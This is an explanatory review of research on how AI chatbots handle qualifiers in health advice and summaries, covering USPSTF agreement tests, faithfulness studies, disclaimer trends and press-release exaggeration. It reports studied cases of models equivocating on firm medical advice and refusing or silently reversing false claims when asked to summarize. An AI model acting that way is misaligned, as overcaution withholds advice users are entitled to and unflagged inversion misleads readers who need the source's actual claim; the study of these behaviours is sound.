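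Both descriptions can be true if "caveat" covers both warnings about the chatbot, such as "Talk to your doctor", which can follow any answer, and warnings about the evidence, such as "The trials were small and the benefit is uncertain". The chatbots gave the first kind in most answers. The overall impression of confidence suggests that they gave much less of the second, though the published counts do not measure it.

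In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of questions about orthodontics (the straightening of teeth), five models hedged in 57 of 500 answers. Fifty of those were answers to questions that contained an invented element, where some doubt was warranted. The models hedged in only 7 of the other 275 answers, which may not be a fault if those questions had settled answers. Even the most cautious model, Claude Opus 4.5, hedged on only 42.2% of the questions with an invented element, and Llama 3.3 hedged on 8.9%.

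Tiller and colleagues also treated some hedges as errors. According to Ticong, they faulted answers in which hedging created a "false balance" between scientific and unscientific claims. For example, an answer that says vaccines may or may not cause autism misleads the reader because of its hedge.

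## The view that models hedge too much and weaken firm advice

People who hold this view worry more about the caution that models add to plain advice than about the caution they remove. For example, the USPSTF plainly recommends colorectal cancer screening for a healthy 60-year-old, with a grade of A. If a chatbot tells that person that screening is a personal decision that depends on many factors, they may conclude that experts are undecided. A parent who reads that a routine vaccine "may be worth discussing" could draw the same conclusion.

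The best evidence that models hedge too much and weaken firm advice comes from their answers to questions about preventive care, which they gave from memory. This evidence shows what advice people get, but it doesn't test paraphrasing. The evidence that models weaken a text they were given comes mostly from summaries of false claims.

### How often models agree with the USPSTF

Johnson and Gaissmaier tested 35 models on all 142 USPSTF recommendations. They tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, including three in both years. For each recommendation, GPT-4o wrote a question from a person the recommendation applied to. The researchers added a statement that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice" and would make the final decision alone. GPT-4.1 mini then judged twice whether each answer matched the recommendation, and the main results cover the cases where both judgments agreed.

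| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | 55.1% | 67.7% |
| Best model | 66.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Worst model | 45.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 50.4% (Llama 4 Scout) |

The three models in both waves scored about the same each time, so the rise in the overall figure came from newer models. That rise is partly due to selection, because the second wave included only each company's strongest models.

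Johnson and Gaissmaier conclude that most disagreements arose because models avoided definite statements. They had GPT-4.1 mini sort the answers into four groups: those recommending the service, those recommending against it, those stating that the evidence was lacking, and those that equivocated or encouraged the user to seek more information or advice. The last group contained 98% of the answers in 2025 and 84.7% in 2026.

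Those figures exaggerate how vague the answers were, since a clear recommendation that ends with "talk to your doctor" can be grouped with "it depends". The two can be hard to tell apart. When a pregnant user asked about breastfeeding counseling, which the USPSTF grades B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the benefits, then called the decision "personal" and said it might depend on the user's goals, time and resources. The judge counted this as both a match with the USPSTF and equivocation. When another user asked about syphilis screening in pregnancy, Claude Opus 4.8 began with "Yes" and cited the A grade. It also suggested talking to an obstetric provider, but the judge classed the answer as a recommendation.

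The prompt caused some of the hedging. When the researchers removed its sentences about non-binding advice in 2026, the share of equivocating answers fell from 84.7% to 50.8%. Agreement with the USPSTF barely changed overall. GPT-5.5 rose from 81.3% to 87.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.8% to 80.6%, so the best score stayed the same.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.5's agreement to 96.0%, the highest in the study. Across all models, 72.3% of answers to prompts asking for this reasoning still equivocated. An answer can evidently hedge and still give the right advice, so the equivocation rate is a poor measure of how often models get firm advice wrong.

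### Firm advice and insufficient evidence

Agreement varied widely by grade.

| Grade | Number of recommendations | Agreement, 2025 | Agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D | 22 | 62% | 83% |
| I | 58 | 28% | 41% |

Models did best on grade C, which leaves the choice to patients and clinicians. Johnson and Gaissmaier suggest this is because a cautious answer already resembles a grade C recommendation. A model that told everyone to weigh the options with a doctor would score well on the eight grade C recommendations even if it had no information about them.

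This view is about firm advice, which here means grades A, B and D. Models conveyed that advice about 72% of the time in 2025 and 85% in 2026, based on agreement rates weighted by the number of recommendations. In 2025 they did worst on grade D, where a vague answer leaves open the option of a test or pill that the panel advises against.

The grade I result is harder to reconcile with this view. If models hedge too much, they should do well where the experts themselves are unsure, but they did worst by far on this grade. By the same weighting, grade I accounts for about two-thirds of all mismatches in 2025 and three-quarters in 2026.

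This is probably because the models expressed the wrong kind of doubt. For example, telling a woman aged 65 to 75 who has smoked that having the ultrasound scan "depends on your health and preferences" implies that a doctor who knows her could settle the question, but the USPSTF says research has not settled it for anyone in this group. Nearly all the grade I mismatches in 2025 must have been answers classed as equivocating, because 98% of all answers were. The label does not show which way those answers leaned, and some may have favored the test before suggesting the user see a doctor.

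Another of Johnson and Gaissmaier's tests suggests that models can often identify the correct grade for a recommendation even when their advice doesn't reflect it. GPT-5.5 gave the right grade for 94.4% of the recommendations when asked only for a letter grade, while its advice agreed with the USPSTF's grades 81.3% of the time. This is some of the best evidence for the view, though the comparison is not quite fair, because the request for a grade specified the USPSTF's scale, while a user's question left the model free to follow other bodies, which sometimes disagree with the panel. Grade I was again the hardest for models to match.

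The study is also limited because one model wrote the questions and another judged the answers. The study did not compare the models with clinicians, who may also soften official advice. It cannot support the worry about vaccines, since the USPSTF's recommendations do not cover them.

### When models disagree with the text they summarize

Models also sometimes weaken a source, as Llama 3.3 tended to do with X-ray sentences. A model may change a claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training, a possible reason that Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*.

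The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presented as the report of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in their main claim, which models would accept in one and reject in the other. In one pair, one document said that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, and the other said that they should sleep on their stomachs, which is false and dangerous. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families for one-sentence summaries, and a model judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) gave each summary one of eight labels. The examples below are invented.

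| Label | Example for the false sleep claim | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | "A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
| Editorial labeling | "A study falsely states that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
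| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safest. However, infants should sleep on their backs." | No |
| Interpretive reframing | "This fictional study is about infant sleep." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarize this document." | No |
| Silent inversion | "A study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs." | No |

The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

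gap = share of faithful summaries when the model accepts the claim − share when it rejects the claim

A gap of zero would mean that the model reported claims it accepted and claims it did not accept equally well. When the researchers asked only for a summary, every model had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 99.0% of its summaries faithful when it accepted the claim and 66.7% when it did not.

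That ranking is misleading for health. Only 52 of the 940 pairs concern health and safety misinformation, while 282 concern stereotypes about groups of people. Claude summarized 25.2% of the false or offensive stereotype documents faithfully, which explains much of its gap. On the 104 documents with false claims about health or science, it was faithful 87.5% of the time, compared with 76.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 64.4% for GPT-4o.

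When GPT-4o summarized unacceptable claims in the categories covering misinformation and stereotypes, it reversed the claim without saying so more often (14.5% of summaries) than it hedged (11.7%). Reversal is a much bigger change than hedging, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot detect it.

### Which stage of training changes the summaries

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to be helpful and safe. It learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better in direct preference optimization (DPO). Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap after each stage in two model families whose developers had released the intermediate versions.

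| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 points | 24.7 points |

A final stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can check, made little consistent difference. The researchers suspect that the pairs of answers used in DPO mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as worse, so the model learns to avoid writing such summaries.

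The researchers do not attribute the gap to DPO alone. In their own training run, supervised fine-tuning already produced about 40% to 45% of the final gap, and another method using the same preference pairs might have had the same effect as DPO. Removing safety-related examples from the training data reduced the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points in the categories covering misinformation and stereotypes. Safety training therefore contributes to the gap, but most of the gap remained without it.

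The type of change also matters for the view that models hedge too much. In those same categories, DPO raised Tulu 3 70B's rate of hedging on unacceptable claims only from 2.3% to 4.9%, while silent inversion rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Hedging was much more common when Zahraei and colleagues used 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Seven models gave unfaithful summaries of 37.2% to 45.7% of the posts, and hedged in 23% to 34%. Silent inversion almost disappeared, with two cases in 4,592 responses, including those from a second test in which the models reasoned first. The researchers think the models softened these claims rather than reversing them because claims in informal posts are less forceful than those in the invented studies.

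The hedging figures for the posts may be too high. Under the judge's instructions, "claims" and "according to the document" count as hedging when they replace a stronger verb, but "the author claims" is a natural way to report what an anonymous person wrote on Reddit. There were also no matching posts with true claims, so it is unclear how often the models would have described accurate posts the same way.

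### When softening a false claim helps the reader

Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where a user asks the model to report what a source says. They agree that the model should step in when someone asks whether to drink bleach. Many health questions fall between these cases, because a person who pastes in a worrying post and asks for a summary probably also wants to know whether to believe it.

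Suppose the post claims that garlic cures high blood pressure, and the model softens this to "may help" in its summary. Readers may be slightly less likely to stop taking prescribed medicine, but they also lose a good reason to distrust the post, because the summary makes it look moderate rather than reckless. Reporting the claim as written and adding that it is false would protect them better. Softening the claim without saying so is even worse for health departments tracking rumors and clinicians recording what patients believe, because they need the original claim.

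Instructing a model to be faithful can stop it from adding visible notes. When told to report only what the document stated, without adding knowledge or opinion, Gemma 3 12B stopped adding separate notes to its summaries of stereotype documents, and its rate of faithful summaries for those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

A model might treat new official advice as a false claim. For example, a model that had mainly learned the USPSTF's 2016 advice on aspirin might soften the firmer 2022 statement when summarizing it. Zahraei and colleagues did not test changes in official advice, so this is only a possibility. They found almost no gap on contested topics, which suggests that a model overrides a source mainly when it has learned a definite answer in training.

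### How HealthBench scores hedging

Counting hedges cannot show whether models hedge too much, because some hedges are correct. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, is meant to reward hedging only where the uncertainty is real. According to the National Law Review, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which physicians wrote for particular conversations. One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty.

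Criteria written for a specific conversation can treat the same hedge differently. In an invented example, one criterion could credit a statement that the evidence on a grade I scan is insufficient, while another could penalize "it depends" as a reply to the 60-year-old who asks about colorectal cancer screening. Such criteria test for excessive hedging more directly than Johnson and Gaissmaier's category of equivocation, which included advice to see a doctor whether or not the answer was in doubt.

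OpenAI's published scores for its GPT-5 models show large gains over earlier models. HealthBench Hard contains the harder conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that at least two physicians validated.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

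These are overall scores, and OpenAI has released several newer models since. A model could raise its overall score by handling emergencies better without hedging any better. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* documents software for running the test, in which the breakdown by theme is off by default. Without the scores for uncertainty, the overall scores cannot show whether models have stopped hedging on settled questions.

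### Disclaimers have become rare

The main reply to this view is that models have become less cautious about medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) looked for disclaimers in answers to 500 common online medical searches, phrased as questions. They asked every model each question three times in early 2025 and grouped the results by the model's release year.

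| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet included them in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

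Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 68.8% of the X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. The figures for written questions are more consistent and more relevant to health advice.

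Sharma and colleagues found that models released in 2025 almost never gave disclaimers, while 98% of the answers in Johnson and Gaissmaier's first wave equivocated or told the user to look further. These findings may not conflict, because the studies used different prompts and counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They deliberately left out suggestions to consult a physician, which Johnson and Gaissmaier grouped with equivocation. Such suggestions were still common in the chatbot answers that Tiller and colleagues collected in 2025.

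Unlike a qualifier, which limits a claim, the disclaimer "I am not a doctor" describes the speaker and could precede good advice or bad. These invented replies to the 60-year-old show that disclaimers and vagueness can each occur without the other.

| | Firm advice | Vague advice |
|---|---|---|
| With a disclaimer | "I'm not a doctor, but you should be screened for colorectal cancer." | "I'm not a doctor. Screening is a personal decision." |
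| Without a disclaimer | "You should be screened for colorectal cancer." | "Screening is a personal decision." |

The fall in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues measured is a move from the top row to the bottom row. The complaint that models hedge too much is about the right-hand column, so the fall does not address it. Their proposal to put a disclaimer in every medical answer would not make vague advice clearer either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer about breastfeeding counseling opened with a reminder that the information was non-binding. The answer also called the counseling a personal decision, although the USPSTF recommends it, and removing the reminder would not have changed that.

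## The view that people drop qualifiers too, and instructed models can do better

Most people who hear about a health study read a news story, press release or summary instead of the study itself, and the people who write these drop qualifiers too. On this view, a model should be compared with those writers rather than with a perfect copy of the source, and a model with good instructions can do better than they do.

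Strong evidence shows that people drop qualifiers, at least in news about research. The evidence that instructed models do better comes mainly from one small trial of summaries of Cochrane reviews. Neither body of evidence covers people who rewrite official guidance, such as communications staff at a health agency.

### Exaggeration in university press releases

Journalists often learn of a study from a press release, which a university's press officers usually draft with the scientists. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) asked whether exaggeration in health news starts with the journalists or with these releases. They collected 462 releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the journal articles they described, and 668 national news stories.

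They took the journal article as the baseline and looked for three ways in which a release or story went beyond it.

1. Advice. The release or story gives advice that the article does not, or gives it more directly. For example, the article suggests that doctors consider a test, and the story tells readers to ask for it.
2. Causal claims. The study only observed people, but the wording moves up a seven-level scale, such as from "drinking wine is associated with" cancer to "drinking wine increases" it.
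3. Inference from animals to humans. The study used animals, cells or simulations, but the release or story describes the result as if it came from people.

Each count covers only the releases it could apply to: 213 for advice, 182 for causal claims and 105 for animal and similar research.

| | Releases with exaggeration | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
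|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio was 56, but exaggerated claims about humans were only about nine times as common in news stories when the press release contained them. The pattern is still strong, since a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about 70% or more of the exaggerated stories in each category followed a release with the same kind of exaggeration.

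Exaggeration did not bring significantly more coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others.

This study was correlational, so it cannot show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a journalist might separately exaggerate a finding about wine and cancer in the same way, especially if the journalist worked from the article. The study also cannot show that a more cautious release would have received just as much coverage. Press officers may have exaggerated most when the research was dull, in which case exaggeration could have increased coverage without the totals showing it.

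Source articles can also overstate their findings. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) estimated that 40% of a later sample of 168 articles on observational research already made causal claims. A press release that repeated such a claim would not count as exaggerated, and neither would a model's summary in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

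The measured rate of exaggeration also depends on the definition used. Bratton and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the 2011 releases that found causal overstatement in 19% of those about observational studies, not 33%. The reanalysis counted only shifts to "can cause" or a plain causal claim, and ignored smaller ones, such as from "linked to" to "might increase".

### Which findings held up

Two later studies repeated the analysis. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from 2011 by leading journals, including *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) coded 348 releases from the 20 universities in the original study, issued in the first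 halves of 2014 and 2015.

| | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with exaggerated advice | 40% | 23% | 51% |
| Releases with exaggerated causal claims | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| Releases with exaggerated claims about humans | 36% | 11% | 21% |
| Odds ratio for news, advice | 6.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 (not significant) |
| Odds ratio for news, causal claims | 20 | 10.9 | 23.7 |
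| Odds ratio for news, claims about humans | 56 | Too few cases | 26.5 |

The result for causal claims held up in both studies. The share of university releases that presented animal research as human research fell, and Bratton and colleagues think this was probably because most of the universities had agreed to mention animals in their releases. Before that, some press officers had left animals out to avoid drawing attention to the laboratories, so a missing condition such as "in mice" does not always come from a wish to impress.

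The result for advice did not hold up. In the 2014–15 sample, 49% of stories contained exaggerated advice when the press release did, and 60% when it did not. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice explains this. If a study links chocolate to less disease and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the coding counts that warning as exaggerated advice. Advice written for doctors also needs different wording for the public. This is a serious problem for applying the method to public health guidance, which consists largely of advice.

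The finding that exaggeration does not increase coverage is also less certain than the link between releases and news. Bratton and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 129 releases and 185 news stories that found the same link, but journalists in that study were 1.5 times as likely to pick up a release if it contained exaggeration.

### What journalists do with caveats

Writers can lose a qualifier by exaggerating a claim or by leaving out a sentence that limits it, such as a warning that a study "cannot say definitively that sugary drinks raise your blood pressure". In their 2016 study, Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal press releases from 2011 to see what happened to these explicit caveats.

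Only 15% of press releases that gave explicit advice included a caveat about it, and only 14% of those that made causal or correlational claims included a caveat about the claims. When a release had a caveat about its advice, 47% of the resulting news stories had one too, compared with 8.5% of stories from other releases. For causal claims, the shares were 46% and 10%. The paper's abstract gives odds ratios of 9.6 for advice and 9.5 for causal claims, but its results section gives 9.5 and 7.6, which fit these percentages better.

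Sumner and colleagues find this encouraging for press officers, since journalists evidently do not routinely ignore caveats. But it also means that more than half of the stories lacked a caveat even though the release had one. This is perhaps the best evidence that people drop qualifiers, because journalists commonly work from press releases. The figure is not quite a rate of loss, since journalists may draw on other sources and do not have to summarize the release.

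Caveats did not seem to make journalists less likely to cover a press release. Releases with a caveat about a causal claim led to news 63% of the time, compared with 47% for those without. Releases with a caveat about advice led to news 48% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### A trial that changed the wording of press releases

To find out whether wording makes a difference, researchers have to change it. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomized trial with nine UK press offices, which sent in drafts of 312 releases. The researchers assigned each draft at random to one of four groups:

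- suggestions to match the headline and main claim to the evidence
- a suggested sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect
- both
- a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage", as a control.

The researchers matched the strength of a claim to the type of study behind it. For observational studies they suggested wording such as "may" or "is associated with", but for experiments they kept or proposed direct claims such as "increases". Likewise, the suggested sentences were caveats only for observational studies.

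The press offices could reject any suggestion, and they accepted 41% of those for headlines, 60% of those for main claims and 59% of the suggested sentences about cause. Many drafts were already cautious before the researchers saw them. As a result, the releases in the different groups were similar. Among releases on observational studies, 76% had a cautious headline with the intervention and 70% without it.

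The researchers therefore analyzed 2,257 news stories in two ways. One analysis compared the groups as randomly assigned, and the other compared releases by their final wording.

| Share of news stories with | Assigned to the change v. not | Release had the wording v. did not |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% v. 52% | 60% v. 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% v. 60% | 67% v. 39% |
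| A statement about cause and effect | 15% v. 10% | 20% v. under 1% |

Only the first column's comparison rests on random assignment, and the only statistically significant difference there was the small one in headlines. The larger differences in the second column are correlational, like those in the earlier studies. Careful press officers may have worked with careful scientists, or on studies that journalists would have reported cautiously anyway. Adams and colleagues point out that the route from release to news is well known, which makes a causal effect plausible, but the trial did not prove an effect that large.

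Neither change reduced coverage. In the randomly assigned groups, 55% of releases led to news whether or not they had received suggestions to match claims to evidence, as did 53% of releases with the added sentence and 56% without it. Bratton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists judged releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither difference affected which releases the trainees thought newsworthy.

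The last row of the table shows that even when the release said whether the study could show cause and effect, about 80% of the stories left this out.

But press officers can change their habits. Bratton and colleagues (2020) compared press releases before and after the widely publicized 2014 paper. Causal overstatement fell from 28% of releases in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the same months of 2015. The publicity may have caused the drop, but so may chance or other changes over that time. In the news, overstatement fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant.

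A smaller drop in the news is what one would expect. Suppose that 70% of stories overstate the claim when the release does, and 15% do so when it does not. The expected share of overstated stories is then

2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%

2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%

Halving the overstatement in releases would remove only about a quarter of it from the news, because journalists add some of their own.

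These results also complicate the case for models. If people overstate less once someone has pointed out the problem, then instructed models should be compared with people who have also been instructed.

### ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane authors

*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a model can outperform the people who now write these summaries. The researchers selected 18 recent Cochrane reviews, each with a plain-language summary by its human authors. ChatGPT-4o wrote a second summary from each review's abstract, using a long prompt that the researchers had based on Cochrane's guidance. They used its first attempt without edits.

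Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. The two editorial members also checked every summary against ten criteria from the Cochrane guidance, which gave 36 assessments of each kind of summary. These are the results for four of the ten criteria.

| Criterion met | ChatGPT-4o | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the limitations of the evidence | 23 of 36 (64%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
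| Summarizes the results sufficiently | 34 of 36 (94%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Has satisfactory key messages | 32 of 36 (89%) | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Uses everyday language without jargon | 27 of 36 (75%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |

The model did much better than the authors on limitations, yet this was the criterion on which both scored lowest. In more than a third of assessments, ChatGPT-4o's account of the limits was inadequate even though the prompt followed guidance that asks for one. (The assessors as a whole also thought 64% of the ChatGPT summaries and 36% of the human ones good enough to submit. The match with the figures for limitations is a coincidence.)

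The two people who applied the trial's ten criteria were co-authors of the study. They were blinded, which reduces the risk of bias, and they correctly identified only 20% of ChatGPT's summaries as its work, but independent assessors would have been better. Each group's 36 assessments also came from 18 summaries, each rated twice, so they provide less information than assessments of 36 separate summaries would.

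The prompt is a larger concern. Early versions led ChatGPT to invent material, omit content or change the meaning, and the researchers revised the prompt until these problems stopped in their pilot tests. We can therefore infer little from the result about what happens when someone pastes in an abstract and asks for a simple version. The prompt and the scoring criteria also came from the same guidance, which the human authors may not have followed. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a trial in which people get the same instructions as the model.

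Nobody compared the certainty of each sentence with the review, which is the main gap in the evidence on qualifiers. The criterion is whether a summary describes the limitations of the evidence. A summary could meet it by mentioning that the trials were small and still turn a low-certainty "may reduce" into "reduces". The trial shows that ChatGPT-4o's summaries more often described the limits of the evidence, but it doesn't show that they kept the right hedge on each finding.

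An earlier test with a different model gave worse results. In Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues' *The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries* (2024), Claude wrote ten summaries of evidence reviews. Three reported the results accurately, four had minor errors, and three had major errors, each time because they gave the wrong total number of participants. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues note that the earlier test used a less detailed prompt than theirs. The model and the reviews also differed, so it is unclear how much the prompt helped.

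### Summaries that people check

An organization would probably have someone check a model's draft before publishing it. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*. They randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three summaries that ChatGPT had helped to write or the three published Cochrane summaries of the same reviews. Readers answered 88.9% of the comprehension questions correctly with the ChatGPT-assisted summaries and 89.0% with the published ones.

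The readers never saw ChatGPT's unchecked work. Devane and colleagues' protocol (2025) called for a prompt that required a clear statement of how certain the evidence was. It also called for two independent experts to review each draft, with up to three rounds of revision. The checkers found and corrected numerical errors before the trial began. The study is good evidence that a model and careful editors together can match Cochrane's authors for reader comprehension, but it doesn't show how many qualifiers the model would have lost alone. An overall comprehension score also doesn't show whether readers understood how certain the evidence was.

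### Headache specialists and AI summaries

Models compare less favorably with specialists who write for other clinicians. In Lozano, Ihara and colleagues' *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten headache specialists each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words on one clinical question. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet answered the same ten questions, using abstracts that the researchers' software retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each specialist then judged the summaries for five questions that other specialists had answered, without knowing who wrote which.

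The specialists' summaries came first in 26 of the 50 rankings. On a ten-point scale, they scored 9.14 for correctness and 8.14 for usefulness. Sonnet scored 9.12 and 7.34. Neither difference from the specialists was statistically significant, though usefulness came close (p = 0.057). GPT-4o scored significantly lower than the specialists on both measures, and Llama 3.1 did so only on usefulness.

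None of these scores measures caveats or overstatement directly. The closest measure was a deduction for misinterpreting the cited research, and the specialists lost the fewest points on it, 0.18 on average. A summary might lose points for presenting a tentative finding as firm, but it might also lose them for other errors, such as confusing two drugs.

The written comments are more useful. One reviewer, who correctly identified the human summary, said the others omitted several contraindications (conditions under which a patient should not have a treatment). Reviewers also valued clarifications such as "it is too premature to draw any definitive conclusion". Readers of health advice need these kinds of qualifiers, but the comments come from a few people and don't measure how often qualifiers are omitted.

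One reviewer described a different failure, in which the AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but sometimes repeated wrong information from poor ones. A model can preserve every qualifier in a weak paper and still mislead, because the paper lacked one that a specialist would have added. The specialists could draw on their own practice and on whole papers, while the models had only abstracts, so the comparison doesn't measure summarizing skill alone. The summaries date from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

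### Which people a model should have to beat

The main reply to this view is that some people keep qualifiers much better than others. ChatGPT-4o described limitations better than the Cochrane authors did, but in Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison it broadened conclusions far more often than the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* did. The two results are compatible, since the tasks, prompts and measures all differed. But saying that models keep qualifiers better than people means little without specifying which people.

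University press officers are the easiest group for a model to outperform, since about a fifth of their releases on observational studies overstated the causal claim, even on the narrower definition. A carefully instructed model might well do better, but the press release studies did not test models on the same articles with the same coding. In the nearest comparison, Belem and colleagues found less distortion in human-written news than in any model's imitation of it.

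Starting in December 2023, writers in the press office of *Science* tested whether ChatGPT Plus could summarize new papers for journalists in the office's style. They concluded that it did not meet their standards, according to CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* Briefly's *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers* reports that they often saw it confuse correlation with causation, the same fault that Sumner and colleagues found in press releases. ChatGPT also overused words such as "groundbreaking", but stopped when the prompt addressed the problem, which supports the idea that instructions help, at least with hype. The judges were writers who do this work themselves, and the model is now old.

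Cochrane authors are a middle case because they are researchers who know the evidence very well, but writing for the public is only one part of a much larger job. Their summaries often depart from Cochrane's standards. Scoring higher than them on a checklist is an achievement for a model, but it does not make the model as careful as a medical editor.

The right standard depends on what the model would replace. A small health department with no medical editor may otherwise rely on a communications officer's rushed rewrite, and a well-instructed model with a human check could improve on that. Someone who could read the USPSTF's aspirin statement would otherwise get the original, with its age limits and bleeding exception intact. If a model drops those qualifiers, the fact that press officers do so too doesn't excuse it. Belem and colleagues make a similar point about news, arguing that a model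 that has learned from human writers to change certainty is still unfaithful to its source.

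## What counts as a lost qualifier and how well it can be measured

Belem and colleagues call a model unfaithful if it changes a claim's certainty, so their standard is the source's wording. The alternative is to ask whether the evidence supports the paraphrase. The same paraphrase can meet one standard and fail the other, so the choice of standard affects how often models appear to go wrong.

### The source's wording or the evidence

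Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many broad claims are justified, because science depends on generalizing from samples and members of the public want to know what a result means for them now. They still defend the source as the standard for judging a summary, because people who ask for a summary want the source's conclusion. They also argue that researchers may have kept a claim narrow because they lacked evidence for a broader one, in which case a model that broadens the claim overrides their decision.

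Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, replies that the study measures fidelity to a text, which is little help in judging whether models distort the evidence. Abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually cautious, so almost any attempt to explain a finding counts as an error. Authors generalize much further in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. Grawitch's main complaint is that the study has no rule for telling an unreasonable extension of a finding from an ordinary one.

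The point about abstracts applies less to the other part of the study, where the models summarized full articles, including their discussion sections. There, the odds of a generalized conclusion were still 6.7 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles. The complaint about the missing rule is harder to answer, as two invented cases show.

| | Well-replicated result | One small trial |
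|---|---|---|
| Source | "Statins lowered cholesterol in this trial." Many other trials found the same. | "Cherry juice lowered blood pressure in this trial." It had 30 participants, and nobody has repeated it. |
| Paraphrase | "Statins lower cholesterol." | "Cherry juice lowers blood pressure." |
| Judged by the source's wording | Too broad | Too broad |
| Judged by the evidence | Justified | Unjustified |

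Under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding, each column would contain one overgeneralization, but only the cherry juice claim would mislead someone making a health decision. Grawitch is right that counting such changes does not measure how many summaries are misleading.

The evidence standard is hard to apply because a scorer has to know the rest of the research, which the source may not describe, and decide how much replication is enough. It also allows a model, without penalty, to replace a source's claim with what it learned in training, as in the silent inversions that Zahraei and colleagues found. Even in the statin case, a person who asked what the trial found would get an answer to a different question.

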